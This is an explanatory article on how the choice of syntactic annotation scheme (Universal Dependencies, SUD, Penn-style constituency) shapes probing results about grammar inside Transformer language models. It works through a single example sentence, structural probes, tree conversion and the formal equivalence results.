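# Do interpretability findings depend on the linguistic theory used to label model internals?

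## What does it mean to label the inside of a language model with a grammar?

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict missing or upcoming words. Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside the network between receiving a sentence and producing a prediction. One common method uses the categories of grammar. Researchers take sentences that linguists have already analysed, run them through the model, and check whether the numbers inside the model correspond to the analysis. If they do, the researchers report that the model "represents syntax", the part of grammar that concerns how words combine into phrases and sentences.

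People produced the analysis in that comparison by following a manual based on a theory about which words belong together and which of them governs the others. Linguists disagree on both points. In "She has slept in the garden", some take the main verb "slept" to govern the auxiliary "has", and others take the auxiliary to govern the main verb. The same model can score differently depending on which analysis is used. In *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020) warned against conflating "theory-driven annotation" with "scientific fact". They noted that many interpretability studies rely on one annotation scheme, Universal Dependencies (UD), often without mentioning that it rests on assumptions that not all linguists accept.

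Syntax is also a convenient test case for the wider practice of attaching human labels to model internals. Most of these labels exist in only one version, so it is hard to tell how much of a finding comes from the label. But sentence structure has several complete sets of labels for the same sentences, so a researcher can swap one set for another and rerun the experiment.

### Inside the model

Virtually all modern language models are Transformers, a network design that dates from 2017. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, gives a plain account of how they work. The model first cuts the text into tokens. Many tokens are whole words, but some are fragments: GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020, splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics". The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers,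 each of which revises them. The vector that a word has at a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. (Linguists annotate words and not fragments, so where a word consists of several tokens the researcher has to combine their vectors or pick one.)

The multilingual version of Google's BERT that Kulmizev and colleagues examined has 12 layers, and at each layer it represents a word with a hidden state of 768 numbers. A six-word sentence therefore produces at least 4,608 unlabeled numbers per layer, and more if the model splits any word into fragments.

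Attention heads move information between words. For each word, an attention head assigns weights to the words in view, and these weights set how much that word's vector draws on the vectors of the others. When the model predicts a verb, an attention head might put a large weight on the verb's subject, even if the subject is much earlier in the sentence. GPT-3 has 9,216 attention heads, 96 in each of its 96 layers. Linguists use "head" in an older, unrelated sense, for a word that governs another word.

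The two main kinds of transformer are bidirectional and causal. BERT is bidirectional, and learns to fill in blanks using the words on both sides. The GPT models are causal, which means they predict each word using only the words before it. Most early work on syntax used BERT, but later work has shifted to causal models.

### One sentence, three trees

A treebank is a collection of sentences that annotators have labeled with syntactic trees. When researchers score a system against a treebank, they treat the treebank's trees as the correct answers and call them gold trees. The trees follow one of several formalisms, which are general ways of representing sentence structure. An annotation scheme combines a formalism with the detailed rules and labels that annotators follow.

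A constituency tree groups words into nested phrases. For English, the conventions of the Penn Treebank are "a de facto standard", in the words of the university lecture slides *UD for English*. In Penn style, the example sentence looks like this:

```
(S (NP (PRP She))
   (VP (VBZ has)
       (VP (VBN slept)
           (PP (IN in)
               (NP (DT the)
                   (NN garden))))))
```

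S stands for sentence, NP for noun phrase, VP for verb phrase and PP for prepositional phrase. The labels directly in front of the words give their parts of speech. According to this tree, "the garden" is a unit inside the larger unit "in the garden", and so on up to the whole sentence. The brackets do not mark the central word of each phrase.

A dependency tree links every word except the root directly to one other word, its head, and has no phrases. There are many conventions for drawing these trees, and Universal Dependencies (UD) began in the mid-2010s as an attempt to agree on one set for all languages. The current version has 37 universal relations. As a basic rule, UD links content words, such as nouns and main verbs, directly to each other and attaches function words, such as auxiliaries, prepositions and determiners, to them as leaves. This makes trees more alike across languages,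 since some languages use a word ending where English uses a preposition. UD's guidelines, *Syntax*, describe this choice as "at odds with many versions of dependency grammar".

```
UD
slept  (root)
├── She     (nsubj: subject)
├── has     (aux: auxiliary)
└── garden  (obl: oblique, here the place)
    ├── in   (case: case marker)
    └── the  (det: determiner)
```

The main alternative is Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD), a convertible variant of UD proposed in *SUD or Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies* (Gerdes, Guillaume and colleagues, 2018). In SUD, the head of a phrase is the word that determines where the phrase can occur, so auxiliaries and prepositions are heads. Determiners still depend on their nouns.

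```
SUD
has  (root)
├── She    (subj: subject)
└── slept  (comp:aux: complement of an auxiliary)
    └── in      (mod: modifier)
        └── garden  (comp:obj: object)
            └── the  (det: determiner)
```

The labels follow the revised set in *Improving Surface-syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD)*, by Gerdes, Guillaume and colleagues. The label on the link between "has" and "slept" follows that paper's example "she has left". An SUD treebank converted automatically from UD would have the vaguer label "udep" on "in", because UD does not record whether a prepositional phrase is a modifier or a complement.

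The SUD tree is taller than the UD tree. A tree's height is the number of links on the longest path from the root to a leaf. It is 2 in UD (from "slept" through "garden" to "the") and 4 in SUD (from "has" through "slept", "in" and "garden" to "the"). SUD trees are also taller on average. In the English treebank that Kulmizev and colleagues used, the average height is 3.48 in UD and 5.11 in SUD, and across their 13 languages it is 4.20 in UD and 5.91 in SUD.

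Even the height of 4 depends on which version of the UD-to-SUD conversion is used. The 2018 version attached every modifier to the auxiliary for simplicity, which would put "in" directly under "has" and reduce the height to 3. *Starting a new treebank?* (Gerdes, Guillaume and colleagues, 2021) describes later rules that place modifiers by word order, which puts "in" under "slept" and gives a height of 4.

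Researchers usually score a predicted dependency tree against a gold tree in one of two ways. The unlabelled attachment score (UAS) is the share of words that have the correct head. The undirected version (UUAS) is the share of gold links that the prediction recovers, regardless of direction. Both ignore the relation labels.

Suppose a method returned exactly the SUD tree above, and a researcher scored it against the UD tree. Only "the" has the same head in both trees, so the UAS is one word in six, or 17%. If direction is ignored, three of the five gold links are present (has–slept, in–garden and the–garden), so the UUAS is 60%. Against the SUD gold tree, the same output would score 100% on both measures.

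### Probes, and three things a successful probe might show

Hidden states are not trees, so researchers train a small model, called a probe, to predict a linguistic label or tree from them while keeping the language model fixed. The simplest probe is a classifier. Researchers train it on one layer's hidden states for many words, each labeled with its part of speech, and then test it on words from new sentences. If it does well, they usually conclude that the layer encodes part of speech.

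In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) probed for whole trees. They looked for a linear transformation of the hidden states (roughly, one fixed way of rotating, stretching and flattening the space they lie in) after which the distances between words match the distances between the same words in a gold tree. They found such transformations for BERT and for ELMo, a slightly older model of a different design, but not for baselines. Hewitt's introduction to the method, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, includes a picture in which lines from each word to the word closest to it approximate the tree that a person would draw. Such an experiment uses gold trees both to train the probe and to score it.

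"The model represents syntax" can then mean at least three things, and they call for different evidence.

**The label can be decoded.** The weakest reading is only that the hidden states contain enough information for some probe to predict the label. Even then, part of the probe's success may come from its own training, since a classifier with enough capacity can learn the task rather than just read out what is already there. Decodability is nearly useless for choosing between UD and SUD. The SUD project describes conversion between the two schemes as almost lossless in both directions, and Gerdes and colleagues expected any difference in performance to disappear for neural parsers with enough training data, because a parser can learn the conversion rules itself. A strong probe could do the same, so if it can recover one tree, it can probably recover the other, however the model organises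 its own representations.

**The model stores the label in a simple form.** Researchers use the structural probe to test this claim. It allows only a linear transformation, which rules out most of the work that a more powerful probe could do on its own. The choice of tree matters here because "She" and "slept" are one link apart in UD and two links apart in SUD, so no single transformation can fit both trees exactly. Two different transformations might still each fit well, in which case the model would hold both analyses in a simple form, or one tree might fit better than the other. Comparisons between schemes with this kind of probe measure that difference in fit, and they depend on the researcher's idea of what counts as simple.

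**The model uses the label.** A hidden state may contain information that has no effect on the output. To show that the model uses the information, researchers need an intervention, an experiment that changes the model's internal state and measures the effect on its predictions. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, cite a 2024 study in which Ferrando and Costa-jussà located a mechanism for subject–verb agreement in Gemma 2B, a small model from Google. When they pushed the model's internal state for Spanish inputs toward its state for English ones, the predicted verb switched between singular and plural.

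That is much better evidence that the model relies on something grammatical, but it still does not show that one tree is the right description. In the example sentence, "She" agrees with "has", not with "slept". SUD links "She" directly to "has", whereas in UD the path between them runs through "slept". A linguist using either scheme could describe the same mechanism in that scheme's terms.

### Which models, languages and grammars the evidence covers

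Graichen and colleagues give the fullest picture of the field. They kept 337 of 636 candidate papers on syntax in Transformers, with a cut-off of July 31, 2025, and extracted 3,074 results. They sorted the methods into three groups: behavioural methods, which look only at a model's output; probing; and mechanistic methods, which examine components such as layers, neurons and attention heads and sometimes intervene on them.

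| Aspect | What dominates |
|---|---|
| Models | BERT supplies 30% of results, BERT and its variants 58% |
| Kind of model | 59% of studies cover only bidirectional models, 28% only causal ones, 13% both |
| Languages | 69% of articles test English alone, 91% include English |
| Phenomena | Formal syntax: parts of speech, agreement, dependency and constituency structure, hierarchy, word order |
| Methods | 81% purely observational, 19% with interventions |

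Far less research covers phenomena on the border between syntax and meaning, such as which noun a pronoun can refer to or how speakers fill in omitted words. The reviewers attribute this partly to convenience, since formal syntax is relatively easy to study with existing tools, especially in English. Treebanks presumably account for much of that ease.

The review is the best quantitative summary of the field, but it does not show how many findings rest on UD, on some older dependency scheme or on Penn-style brackets, because none of the 32 variables in its database records the formalism or annotation scheme behind a result. Dependency relations and constituency trees share a single category. A separate category, "hierarchical structure", is supposed to hold properties "independent of specific formalisms", yet its first example is tree depth. Depth, also called height, is among the properties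 that depend most plainly on the scheme, as the values of 2 and 4 for the example sentence show. The reviewers are only partly to blame, since they built their categories from the terms the studies themselves use, and they call for "more explicit theoretical commitments" in future work.

This affects how to read the headline numbers. Of 147 studies that used probes, 85% report that they recovered syntactic information, and 79% of 140 mechanistic papers report clear supporting evidence. Graichen and colleagues note that publication bias may inflate the 85% figure. Studies that used trees also measured success against the gold trees they had adopted, so the percentages don't show whether different trees would have done as well or better.

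Behavioural tests depend less on the choice of grammar. A typical item in BLiMP, a benchmark of English sentence pairs, checks whether the model gives a higher probability to "Many girls insulted themselves" than to "Many girls insulted herself". The right answer is the sentence speakers accept, so scoring the item doesn't require a syntactic tree. On such tests, models do clearly better on some phenomena than on others, while probing studies report similar success rates across all of them. The reviewers take this mismatch as further evidence that a successful probe does not, by itself, reliably measure how well a model represents syntax or whether it uses that representation.

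The evidence is also getting old, because probing, the most common method for studying dependency and constituency structure, has declined. The number of probing studies on bidirectional models fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023, after an influential critique of probing. The database contains almost no probing studies of causal models. Graichen and colleagues suspect this is a historical accident, because most work on causal models dates from 2024 and 2025, when probing had become less popular, though many mechanistic papers still include a probe.

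Some work from after the cut-off has applied treebank trees to newer models. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) looks for structure that UD leaves out, but still checks the quality of its 13 structural probes on an English UD treebank. Their best UUAS is between 0.56 and 0.67, depending on the model. The main analysis compares conditions within the same probe rather than relying on those scores. It finds that an effect involving the subject and verb of an embedded clause has opposite signs in finite clauses ("that she sleeps") and infinitival ones ("her to sleep"). UD's relation labels do not distinguish finite from non-finite clauses, so a fairly ordinary UD probe can apparently pick up a contrast that those labels omit.

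*Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) covers five models and breaks down probe performance by 41 dependency labels. The probes do fairly well on copulas and adjectival modifiers, and worse on coordinated words and the verbs of relative clauses. A label's frequency in the corpus does not fully explain the ranking. At least one of the labels, "rcmod" for relative clauses, belongs to the older Stanford scheme from which UD developed, so these scores and the UUAS figures above are based on different reference annotations.

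In all five models, performance also drops steeply as the distance between linked words increases over the first few words, then levels off. That distance depends partly on the annotation scheme. In the English treebank of Kulmizev and colleagues, the average link spans 3.13 words in UD and 2.94 in SUD. All else being equal, this should make SUD's links slightly easier for a probe to recover, but the two trees also differ in other ways.

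SUD annotations are now also used as the correct answers when testing language models. *AfriSUD* (2026) is a collection of SUD treebanks for African languages. In its evaluation, a model receives a sentence with its list of words and must give each word's dictionary form, part of speech, head and relation. Even within SUD, different language teams annotated serial verbs (several verbs in a row that share one clause) in two ways, and the collection's statistics have to merge the two labels. The evaluation tests behaviour, so a good result shows that a model can write an SUD tree on request, but not that its hidden states are arranged like one.

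## Where do treebanks disagree, and what is lost in converting one into another?

The AfriSUD teams differed over serial verbs, which English hardly has. Most differences between treebanks involve far more common words. In the 13 treebanks of Kulmizev and colleagues, the prepositions, postpositions and auxiliaries that UD and SUD treat differently make up between 2% (Korean) and 39% (Japanese) of the words. The average Korean tree is therefore almost the same height in UD (3.86) as in SUD (4.07), while the average Japanese tree is nearly twice as tall in SUD (8.18) as in UD (4.40).

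The table lists the main disputed conventions. Minimalism is the current form of Noam Chomsky's theory of syntax. A trace is a silent element that marks the place a word has moved from.

| Convention | Example | One analysis | Another analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary | "has chosen" | "chosen" is the head (UD) | "has" is the head (SUD) |
| Preposition | "to Mary" | "Mary" is the head (UD) | "to" is the head (SUD) |
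| Copula (linking verb) | "is happy" | "happy" is the head (UD) | "is" is the head (SUD) |
| Determiner | "the boy" | "boy" is the head (UD and SUD) | "the" is the head (Word Grammar, much Chomskyan work) |
| Coordination | "Ann, Bob and Eve" | "Bob" and "Eve" both depend on "Ann" (UD) | "Bob" depends on "Ann", and "Eve" on "Bob" (SUD) |
| Phrase shape | "the old stone bridge" | One flat phrase of four words (Penn Treebank) | [the [old [stone bridge]]] (Minimalism) |
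| Silent elements | "What did he eat?" | "What" depends directly on "eat" (UD) | A trace follows "eat" (Penn Treebank, Minimalism) |
| Word boundaries | "the army's" | "'s" is a word of its own (UD) | "'s" is an ending of "army" |

### Content words or function words as heads

The 2021 article *Universal Dependencies* sets out the reasoning of UD's designers. Their main argument, that trees should be parallel across languages, also applies to copulas. English needs a copula in "The houses are new", while Waskia, a language of Papua New Guinea, expresses the same thing with only the words for "houses", "the" and "new". If "new" is the head, the subject depends on it in both languages, and the English tree just has an extra leaf for "are". If "are" is the head, the two trees have different roots.

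For practical reasons, the designers also needed annotators to work quickly and consistently, and people without linguistic training to be able to read the result. Direct links between verbs and nouns make it easier to write programs that extract facts from text.

The theory behind this comes from the French linguist Lucien Tesnière, whose 1959 book is the starting point of modern dependency grammar. Tesnière treated a combination such as "has arrived" as a single unit, a nucleus, in which one word carries the grammar and the other the meaning. A dependency tree cannot have a two-word node, so annotators have to pick one of the words to represent the nucleus. De Marneffe, Nivre and Zeman (2024), in *Function Words in Universal Dependencies*, insist that a link from a content word to a function word records only that the function word belongs to the nucleus, not that it is subordinate. Readers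 can tell such links from other dependencies by their labels. The usual attachment scores ignore labels, so they give the link between "slept" and "has" the same weight as the one between "slept" and "garden", although UD's designers regard only the second as a dependency in the strict sense.

Critics appeal to distribution (where a phrase can occur), which SUD uses to identify heads. Gerdes and colleagues point out that "Mary slept" is grammatical but "To Mary slept" is not, so "Mary" cannot be the head of "to Mary". Likewise, "chosen" can never replace "has chosen".

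Osborne (2015), in *Diagnostics for Constituents*, adds evidence from the tests that textbooks use to find phrases. In a dependency tree, a word and everything below it form a unit, which Osborne equates with a constituent. In "Fred has eaten", "eaten" is such a unit if "has" is the head, and "has" is one if "eaten" is the head. Osborne ran six tests on both words. "Eaten" passes five, and "has" fails all six. For example, "eaten" can move to the front ("and eaten Fred certainly has") and can answer a question ("What has Fred done?" "Eaten."). It fails only clefting, since nobody says "It is eaten that Fred has".

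This is fairly strong evidence about auxiliaries in English, the only language Osborne tested, though the tests themselves are open to dispute. Osborne also uses the tests to argue that a finite verb phrase such as "likes to drink expensive beer" is not a constituent, which would favour dependency trees over constituency trees. But "Drank the expensive beer" is a finite verb phrase, and it can answer the question "He did what?"

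UD's designers would accept much of this criticism. They write in *Universal Dependencies* that their trees show which participants and modifiers go with which predicate, and do not necessarily capture the constituents inside a phrase. Osborne's tests are therefore evidence against treating UD trees as representations of surface phrases, but they do not show that UD fails at its intended purpose. Osborne and Gerdes reached a harsher conclusion in *The status of function words in dependency grammar* (2019), where they wrote that UD's choices about function words are "not supported linguistically". They still valued the treebanks highly, because other linguists can convert them into a format with better linguistic support.

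Neither scheme follows its own principle consistently. The distribution test gives good reason to treat "the" as the head of "the boy", since "boy" and "the boy" occur in different places. Gerdes and colleagues acknowledge this but keep the noun as head, as most dependency grammarians do. In UD, the root of the French future "je me promènerai" ("I will walk") is the main verb, but the root of the near-synonym "je vais me promener" is "vais" ("go"). De Marneffe and colleagues explain that "vais" has not fully become an auxiliary.

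Choosing function words or content words as heads greatly changes the tree. Osborne (2024), in *The Status of Function Words in Dependency Grammar*, draws "I am wondering whether the students have been working on syntax" both ways. With function words as heads throughout, including determiners, the tree has eight levels and an average of 0.3 words between a word and its head. With content words as heads, it has four levels and an average of 1.4 words in between. The head comes first in eight of the ten links in the first tree but only two in the second, which changes English from a head-initial language to a head-final one.

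Experiments with parsers, the programs that assign trees automatically, test which trees are easier to learn, not which analysis is correct, and their results are mixed. Gerdes and colleagues cite four studies from 2012 to 2017 in which parsers did better with function words as heads. Wisniewski and Lacroix, in *A Systematic Comparison of Syntactic Representations of Dependency Parsing*, converted particular UD constructions into the more traditional form in all of the project's languages and found no systematic improvement.

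### Coordination, nesting, silent elements and word boundaries

UD's designers regard coordinated elements as equals, and make the first one the parent of the others only because a tree needs a parent. Gerdes and colleagues prefer a chain, in which each element is the parent of the next, arguing that languages tend to keep dependencies short.

One advantage of the UD convention is that it distinguishes two readings of "tea and milk or lemon". If the choice is between lemon and tea with milk, "lemon" depends on "tea". If tea comes with either milk or lemon, "lemon" depends on "milk". A plain chain links "lemon" to "milk" on both readings. Gerdes and colleagues reply that UD solves only part of the problem, since "lemon" also depends on "tea" in a simple list such as "tea, milk or lemon".

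UD loses nesting among auxiliaries. In "they could have gone home", both "could" and "have" attach directly to "gone", so the links don't show that "could" applies to "have gone" as a whole. De Marneffe and colleagues acknowledge this loss and see no guarantee that a reader can always recover the nesting from word order, though in English this is usually possible.

Penn Treebank trees are also flat by the standards of many syntacticians. Kennedy (2025), in *Evidence of Hierarchically-Complex Syntactic Structure Within BERT's Word Representations*, points out that they lack the strictly binary branching of Minimalism. Minimalist trees differ even more from dependency trees. In a dependency tree, "what" is one link away from "eat" in "What did you see him eat?" and one link away from "ate" in "What did you think he ate?" A Minimalist tree has more layers between the two words in the second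 sentence, because "think" takes a full clause and "see" takes something smaller.

UD's basic trees contain no silent elements, which can change the role of a pronounced word. In "Mary may buy a book and Sam may too", the first "may" is a leaf attached to "buy". The second has no main verb to attach to, so annotators make it the head of its clause and label it a conjunct. A scheme that treats auxiliaries as heads makes both instances of "may" heads.

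Annotators first have to decide what counts as a word. Japanese is written without spaces, and there are three traditions for dividing it into words. Under the tradition that the UD treebanks follow, 23% of Japanese words are case markers such as postpositions, the highest share among the 72 languages that de Marneffe and colleagues compared. Under another, these markers would be word endings, and Japanese would have few function words.

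Segmentation also affects tree height. Osborne analyses a Turkish word with a stem and six suffixes. The structure inside the word has seven levels if the suffixes are heads and two if the stem is the head. So finer segmentation makes function-headed trees much taller and content-headed trees mainly wider. Part of the gap between the two heights for Japanese must come from how the annotators segmented the text.

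### From phrases to dependencies and back

To convert a constituency tree into a dependency tree, a program needs a table of head rules that specifies which part of each kind of phrase supplies the head word. The program starts with the smallest phrases and passes each head word upward. Within each phrase, the head words of the other parts become dependents of the head word selected by the table.

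The running example, "She has slept in the garden", has five places where two parts meet in its Penn-style tree. Two different head tables give these results:

| Phrase | Parts | Head word if function words win | Head word if content words win |
|---|---|---|---|
| NP | the + garden | garden | garden |
| PP | in + NP | in | garden |
| Inner VP | slept + PP | slept | slept |
| Outer VP | has + VP | has | slept |
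| S | NP (She) + VP | has | slept |

The function-word column produces exactly the links of the SUD tree, and the content-word column produces exactly those of the UD tree. The differences between the trees all follow from how the two tables treat prepositions and auxiliaries. With two options at each of five places, the same Penn-style tree can yield 32 different dependency trees. These include the UD and SUD trees, as well as one in which "the" is the head of "the garden".

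Converting Penn brackets to UD or SUD adds heads, which the brackets do not mark, but removes phrase labels and some phrase groupings. In the UD tree for "She has slept in the garden", all the direct dependents of "slept" are on the same level, so the tree does not group "slept in the garden" as a phrase. The SUD tree keeps that phrase but loses "has slept in the garden", because "She" and "slept" both depend on "has".

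Converting a UD tree into a Penn-style tree requires adding structure that the UD tree lacks. From the links alone, the simplest result is a flat structure: [She has slept [in the garden]]. To produce the Penn-style tree, a program needs names for the phrases and rules that turn the relation labels into layers. One rule might place a subject outside the verb phrase, another might open a new verb phrase for each auxiliary, and a third might wrap a noun phrase and its preposition in a prepositional phrase. Whoever writes these rules adds a theory of English phrases that the dependency tree did not contain.

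### What the equivalence results prove

*Parallel Trees* (Alzetta, Miaschi and colleagues, 2025) reports that linguists often treat the two formalisms as notational variants, although there is no consensus on the formal details. The classic results, from the 1960s, establish less than the term "notational variants" suggests.

In 1964, David Hays defined when a dependency tree and a constituency tree of the same sentence correspond. In his definition, which Osborne quotes, the words of every constituent must form a connected piece of the dependency tree, and every word together with everything below it must form a constituent. The UD and SUD trees of the running sentence both correspond to the Penn-style tree in this sense, as do the other 30 trees. Any table of head rules yields a dependency tree that corresponds to the original, so correspondence cannot help anyone choose between UD and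 SUD.

Haim Gaifman's theorem, published in 1965, is about grammars rather than single trees. It covers context-free phrase-structure grammars, in which a rule can expand a phrase regardless of what surrounds it, and dependency grammars whose links never cross. Gaifman proved that for every grammar of either kind, some grammar of the other kind accepts exactly the same sentences. This property, called weak equivalence, does not require the two grammars to give those sentences corresponding trees.

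Two grammars can accept the same sentences but assign them trees with little in common. Any context-free grammar can be rewritten in Greibach normal form, where every rule begins with a word. Making that word the head of whatever follows it in the rule produces a dependency grammar that accepts the same sentences. But this makes "She" the root of "She has slept in the garden", an analysis linguists would reject.

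Gaifman also considered the stronger requirement that the trees correspond. Every dependency grammar of this kind has a matching phrase-structure grammar, but only a restricted class of phrase-structure grammars has a matching dependency grammar. Neither result provides a method for converting a particular treebank, and real dependency treebanks contain crossing links, which the theorem does not cover. The results also don't address whether two equivalent grammars can still differ as accounts of a mechanism.

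In a 2010 opinion piece, the computational linguist Owen Rambow drew a more useful distinction between syntactic content, which is what an analysis asserts about a sentence, and the type of representation used to express it. The claims that "She" is the subject and that "slept in the garden" forms a unit are both content. A tree whose nodes are all words is one type of representation, and a tree with words only at the bottom and labelled phrases above them is another. Either type can express many different contents, and conversion between treebanks works to the extent that their content is the same.

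UD and SUD are both dependency representations, but they link function words such as "has" and "in" differently. A SUD tree and a phrase-structure tree with marked heads are different types of representation but share much of their content. UD and the Penn Treebank differ in both ways, so if an experiment finds that a model fits one of them better, the reason could be the presence of phrases or the treatment of function words.

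### What happens between UD and SUD

The converter that Gerdes and colleagues published in 2018 turns UD trees into SUD trees in three steps:

1. It rearranges coordinations, names and fixed expressions so that each element attaches to the previous one instead of the first.
2. It reverses the links of auxiliaries, copulas, prepositions and subordinating conjunctions, and moves dependents such as the subject up to the new head.
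3. It replaces the UD labels with SUD labels.

The second step causes the most trouble, because several function words may attach to one content word (up to seven in the Japanese treebank), and the UD tree does not rank them. The converter ranks them by a general hierarchy, with subordinating conjunctions above auxiliaries, and tense and aspect auxiliaries above voice auxiliaries. Where the hierarchy does not determine the order, the function word closest to the content word becomes its head, the next closest becomes the head of that one, and so on. This gives the right nesting for "could have gone", but annotators did not mark this nesting; the converter's rules produced it.

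Gerdes and colleagues converted 122 UD treebanks into SUD and back again, then compared the results with the originals. The median unlabelled attachment score (UAS) was 98.8%. The median labelled attachment score, which also requires the right relation label, was 94.1%. The lowest UAS was 85.0%, for a Yoruba treebank, and the lowest labelled score was 71.8%, for a Korean one. These results come from the 2018 conversion rules, which included language-specific rules only for French.

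A high round-trip score doesn't guarantee an accurate conversion, because a link that both converters wrongly leave alone comes back unchanged and counts as correct. Gerdes and colleagues mention this limitation. The scores also compare the original UD trees with the UD trees converted back from SUD, so they don't measure whether the SUD trees match what a trained SUD annotator would have drawn.

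### Disagreement, error and second opinions

When a UD annotator makes "slept" the root and a SUD annotator makes "has" the root, neither has made an annotation error, because both have followed their manuals. For some sentences, however, the manual has no good answer. Swedish speakers can say "Hon började sjunga" ("She began to sing") with or without the infinitive marker "att". True auxiliaries never take "att", while ordinary verbs like "gillade" ("liked") require it, so "började" is halfway between the two. *Universal Dependencies* acknowledges that annotators must make a "somewhat arbitrary choice" here, and that choice determines which verb is the root.

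Annotators may disagree because a case is debatable or because one of them made a mistake. In "Linguistically debatable or just plain wrong?" (2014), Barbara Plank, Dirk Hovy and Anders Søgaard examined part-of-speech annotation and concluded that most disagreements concerned debatable cases. Disagreements about trees may well be different, since an annotator has to choose a head for every word as well as a category.

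Treebanks contain annotation errors. When de Marneffe and colleagues counted function words across the UD collection, they excluded treebanks in which violations of the function-word guidelines affected 1% or more of the words. But an odd annotation is not always an error. Gerdes and colleagues found 323 words attached as auxiliaries in one Korean treebank, and none had the part-of-speech tag for auxiliaries. They say such mismatches may be mistakes, may come from multiword expressions, or may reflect a special use of the label that the conversion rules should respect.

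Converting a treebank does not correct its annotation errors. Suppose a UD annotator misreads "She saw the man in the garden" and attaches "garden" to "man" when the seeing took place in the garden. The converter will attach "in" to "man", so the SUD tree will contain the same misreading. If a probe then does equally well on both versions, this does not confirm the original annotation, because nobody rechecked the sentence.

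The SUD treebanks that Kulmizev and colleagues used are conversions of their UD treebanks. This mostly helps their comparison, because the sentences and most of the annotators' mistakes are identical, so a difference in scores has to come from the conventions or the converter. It is more of a problem when researchers treat results from two formalisms as separate evidence. As Kennedy notes, the gold dependency trees in Hewitt and Manning's structural probe experiments were derived from the phrase structure of the Penn Treebank. Success with those trees and with Penn constituents would therefore both depend on the same annotators' decisions.

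Independent annotations of the same sentences are hard to find. A dataset from 2013 had constituency and dependency trees for nine languages, but Alzetta and colleagues report that programs generated most of the annotation and nobody revised it by hand. Their own resource pairs existing constituency and dependency treebanks. In 2018, Gerdes and colleagues were annotating a new treebank directly in SUD, but they planned to produce its UD version by conversion, so the UD trees would not be independent annotations.

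## How does the choice of tree enter a probe's score?

Hewitt and Manning's structural probe is trained and scored against gold trees, so the treebank's conventions determine both what the probe is trained to predict and what counts as a correct prediction. The choice of treebank does not change the model's hidden states.

### From hidden states to a tree

The method first converts a tree into distances between words, where the distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. Words at distance 1 are directly linked, so a complete list of distances determines the tree, except for the direction of its links.

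The distance probe consists of a single matrix, B. Multiplying a word's hidden state h by B gives a new vector. The predicted distance between words i and j is the squared length of the difference between their new vectors:

```
predicted distance(i, j) = ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²
```

Training adjusts B to bring these predictions as close as possible to the gold distances. For a sentence of n words, the loss is

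```
(1 / n²) × sum over all i, j of | gold distance(i, j) − ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² |
```

and training minimises the total over all sentences. Dividing by n² stops long sentences from dominating.

Hewitt and Manning squared the distance because it worked better in practice, but left open why it did. Andy Coenen and colleagues later suggested a geometric reason. If each link in a tree is a step of length 1, at right angles to all the other steps, then by Pythagoras the squared distance between two words equals the number of links between them. Unsquared distance cannot match the number of links in every tree. In the UD tree of "She has slept in the garden", "She", "has" and "garden" are each one link from "slept" and two links from one another. Any two of them would therefore have to lie on opposite sides of "slept", which is impossible for three points.

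Testing the hypothesis on a single sentence would show almost nothing. There are 1,296 possible undirected trees over six words, and with six hidden states of 768 numbers each, some B can nearly always produce any of them. The hypothesis is meaningful only because the same B has to work for every sentence, including those the probe has not seen in training.

Distances do not show which of two linked words is the head, so Hewitt and Manning trained a separate depth probe with its own matrix. Its target is the number of links between a word and the root:

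```
predicted depth(i) = ‖B′h_i‖²
```

A standard algorithm extracts a tree from the predicted distances by finding the minimum spanning tree, which connects all the words with the smallest total distance. Kulmizev and colleagues added directions by making the word with the smallest predicted depth the root and allowing links only from a shallower word to a deeper one.

The annotation scheme enters at almost every step:

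| Step | What the scheme determines |
|---|---|
| Dividing the sentence into words | Which vectors the probe compares |
| Training the distance probe | The target for every pair of words |
| Training the depth probe | The root, and the target depth of every other word |
| Building the spanning tree | Only the assumption that the structure is a tree whose nodes are all words |
| Scoring | Which links and heads count as correct |

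UD and SUD share the assumption in the fourth row. The algorithm returns a tree even when the hidden states contain nothing like one.

### The running sentence under two schemes

These are the gold distances for the running sentence, with UD before the slash and SUD after it:

| | has | slept | in | the | garden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **She** | 2 / 1 | 1 / 2 | 3 / 3 | 3 / 5 | 2 / 4 |
| **has** | | 1 / 1 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 4 | 2 / 3 |
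| **slept** | | | 2 / 1 | 2 / 3 | 1 / 2 |
| **in** | | | | 2 / 2 | 1 / 1 |
| **the** | | | | | 1 / 1 |

The UD and SUD trees give different distances for 10 of the 15 word pairs. A probe learns to put "slept" and "garden" one link apart if it is trained on UD, and two apart if it is trained on SUD. For "She" and "the", the target distance is three links in UD and five in SUD.

Hewitt and Manning anticipated part of this problem. In a footnote, they argue that predicting distances instead of heads helps avoid "somewhat arbitrary decisions" about prepositions, determiners and auxiliaries, because a model could disagree with the treebank about these and still encode roughly the same overall structure. That works for "has" and "slept", which are one link apart whichever word is the head. But the choice of head also determines where other words attach. When "has" replaces "slept" as the head of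 the clause, "She" attaches to "has" instead, and its distances to four of the other five words change.

A UD-trained probe that reproduced every UD distance and depth in this sentence exactly would get three of five links (60%) and one of six heads (17%) right against the SUD tree, the same scores the SUD tree gets against UD. Hewitt and Manning also report a rank correlation between predicted and gold distances, which they compute word by word. Pooled over the 15 word pairs here, the correlation is 0.64, compared with 1 for a perfect match.

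Hewitt and Manning got their results with a third kind of tree, Stanford Dependencies, the predecessor of UD. They assumed that a model that captures most aspects of Stanford Dependencies must understand English syntactic structure. The basic Stanford trees make prepositions heads, as SUD does, but attach auxiliaries to the main verb, as UD does.

The scheme also affects explanations of agreement. Hewitt's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* discusses the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". In its tree, "chef" is one link from "was" and "store" is four links away, which could explain why a model makes the verb agree with "chef" even though "store" is right next to it. In UD, "chef" would be two links from "was", just as "She" is two links from "has", and "store" would still be four links away, so the explanation would still hold but be weaker.

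### Why equal scores can mean different things

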